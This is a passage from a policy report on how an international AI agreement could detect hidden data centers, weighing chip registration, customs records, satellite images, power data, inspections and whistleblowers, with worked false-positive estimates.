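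Registering new chips would still narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips can reach a hidden site, searchers only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began. Those chips will age and break, but better algorithms let the surviving ones do more.

Governments can start now on a rougher count of AI chips, using customs records. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared data centers need. This would miss chips made domestically or smuggled in.

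### What power data, inspections and people can add

Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplementary method of verification, separate from their six main layers. They consider the supplementary methods either too narrow or too easy to defeat. Three of the six main layers rely on security features inside the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and still need substantial research. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which governments could use much sooner.

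| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it requires | Main weakness in a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction and large cooling equipment | No cooperation | Many ordinary buildings look similar |
| Chip records | Chips missing from their declared location | Registration at the factory, then access to check | Chips sold before registration began |
| Power data | A large, steady demand for electricity | Data from the utility | Other businesses have the same demand |
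| Inspections | The chips themselves | An address and the state's consent | Inspectors can visit few places |
| Whistleblowers | Where the site is and what it does | A person who knows and can report safely | A small or loyal staff may stay silent |

Power data are most useful when they are broken down by customer. A site that draws 10 MW around the clock uses about 88 gigawatt-hours a year. That is less than 0.02 percent of the electricity used in a country that consumes 500 terawatt-hours a year, too little to notice in national statistics. A utility can easily see a 10 MW customer on its meters, and data centers stand out from most offices and shops because their demand hardly falls at night.

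Many other customers also use power steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten list chip factories, smelters, paper mills and large hospital campuses, along with 137 U.S. cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW. For comparison, a 2023 study estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 MW, and said this was probably an undercount. At 1 MW, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges also have demand similar to that of data centers.

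Combining power data with images should help, because few buildings will both look like a data center and use power like one. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two kinds of evidence as independent, but both could wrongly flag a refrigerated warehouse for the same reason. It cools its contents day and night, which requires large cooling equipment and steady power. If each kind of evidence wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary buildings and the errors were independent, both together would flag only 100 of the million buildings in the first example. If instead a tenth of the 10,000 buildings that wrongly look like data centers also have steady demand, 1,000 false positives remain.

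Inspections can settle such cases, since a person inside the building can see whether it contains AI chips or frozen food. But they are a poor way to search, and Baker and colleagues expect other methods to identify suspect sites first. Wasil and colleagues suggest challenge inspections, which the chemical weapons treaty allows at short notice when another state suspects a violation. A government with something to hide may refuse, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation. An ambiguous satellite image would then matter more, because the observed state would have to admit inspectors or break the agreement.

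Whistleblowers can explain what is inside a site, as a defector did in Iraq, and this is the information that images most often lack. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but these counts probably omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. If 300 people know about a hidden project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95 percent, compared with 26 percent if only 30 people know.

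The true chance that a whistleblower comes forward could be much lower, because a single policy of vetting and surveillance can silence all the staff at once. Smaller sites need fewer staff and have less visible cooling equipment, so both kinds of evidence weaken. AI may also take over more of the engineering work, leaving fewer people who could report a site. Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings between inspectors and employees, to make it harder for a government to stop a potential whistleblower from speaking. Wasil and colleagues also suggest financial rewards, citing a US program that pays people who report securities fraud between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting penalties.

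Even a vague tip would greatly reduce the number of buildings to inspect. Suppose a former employee says only that a certain district contains a hidden data center. If the district has 1,000 large buildings, the program from the first example would return about ten false positives instead of 10,000, and would have a 90 percent chance of flagging the data center. Inspectors with New START's annual inspection quota could visit every flagged building within a year.
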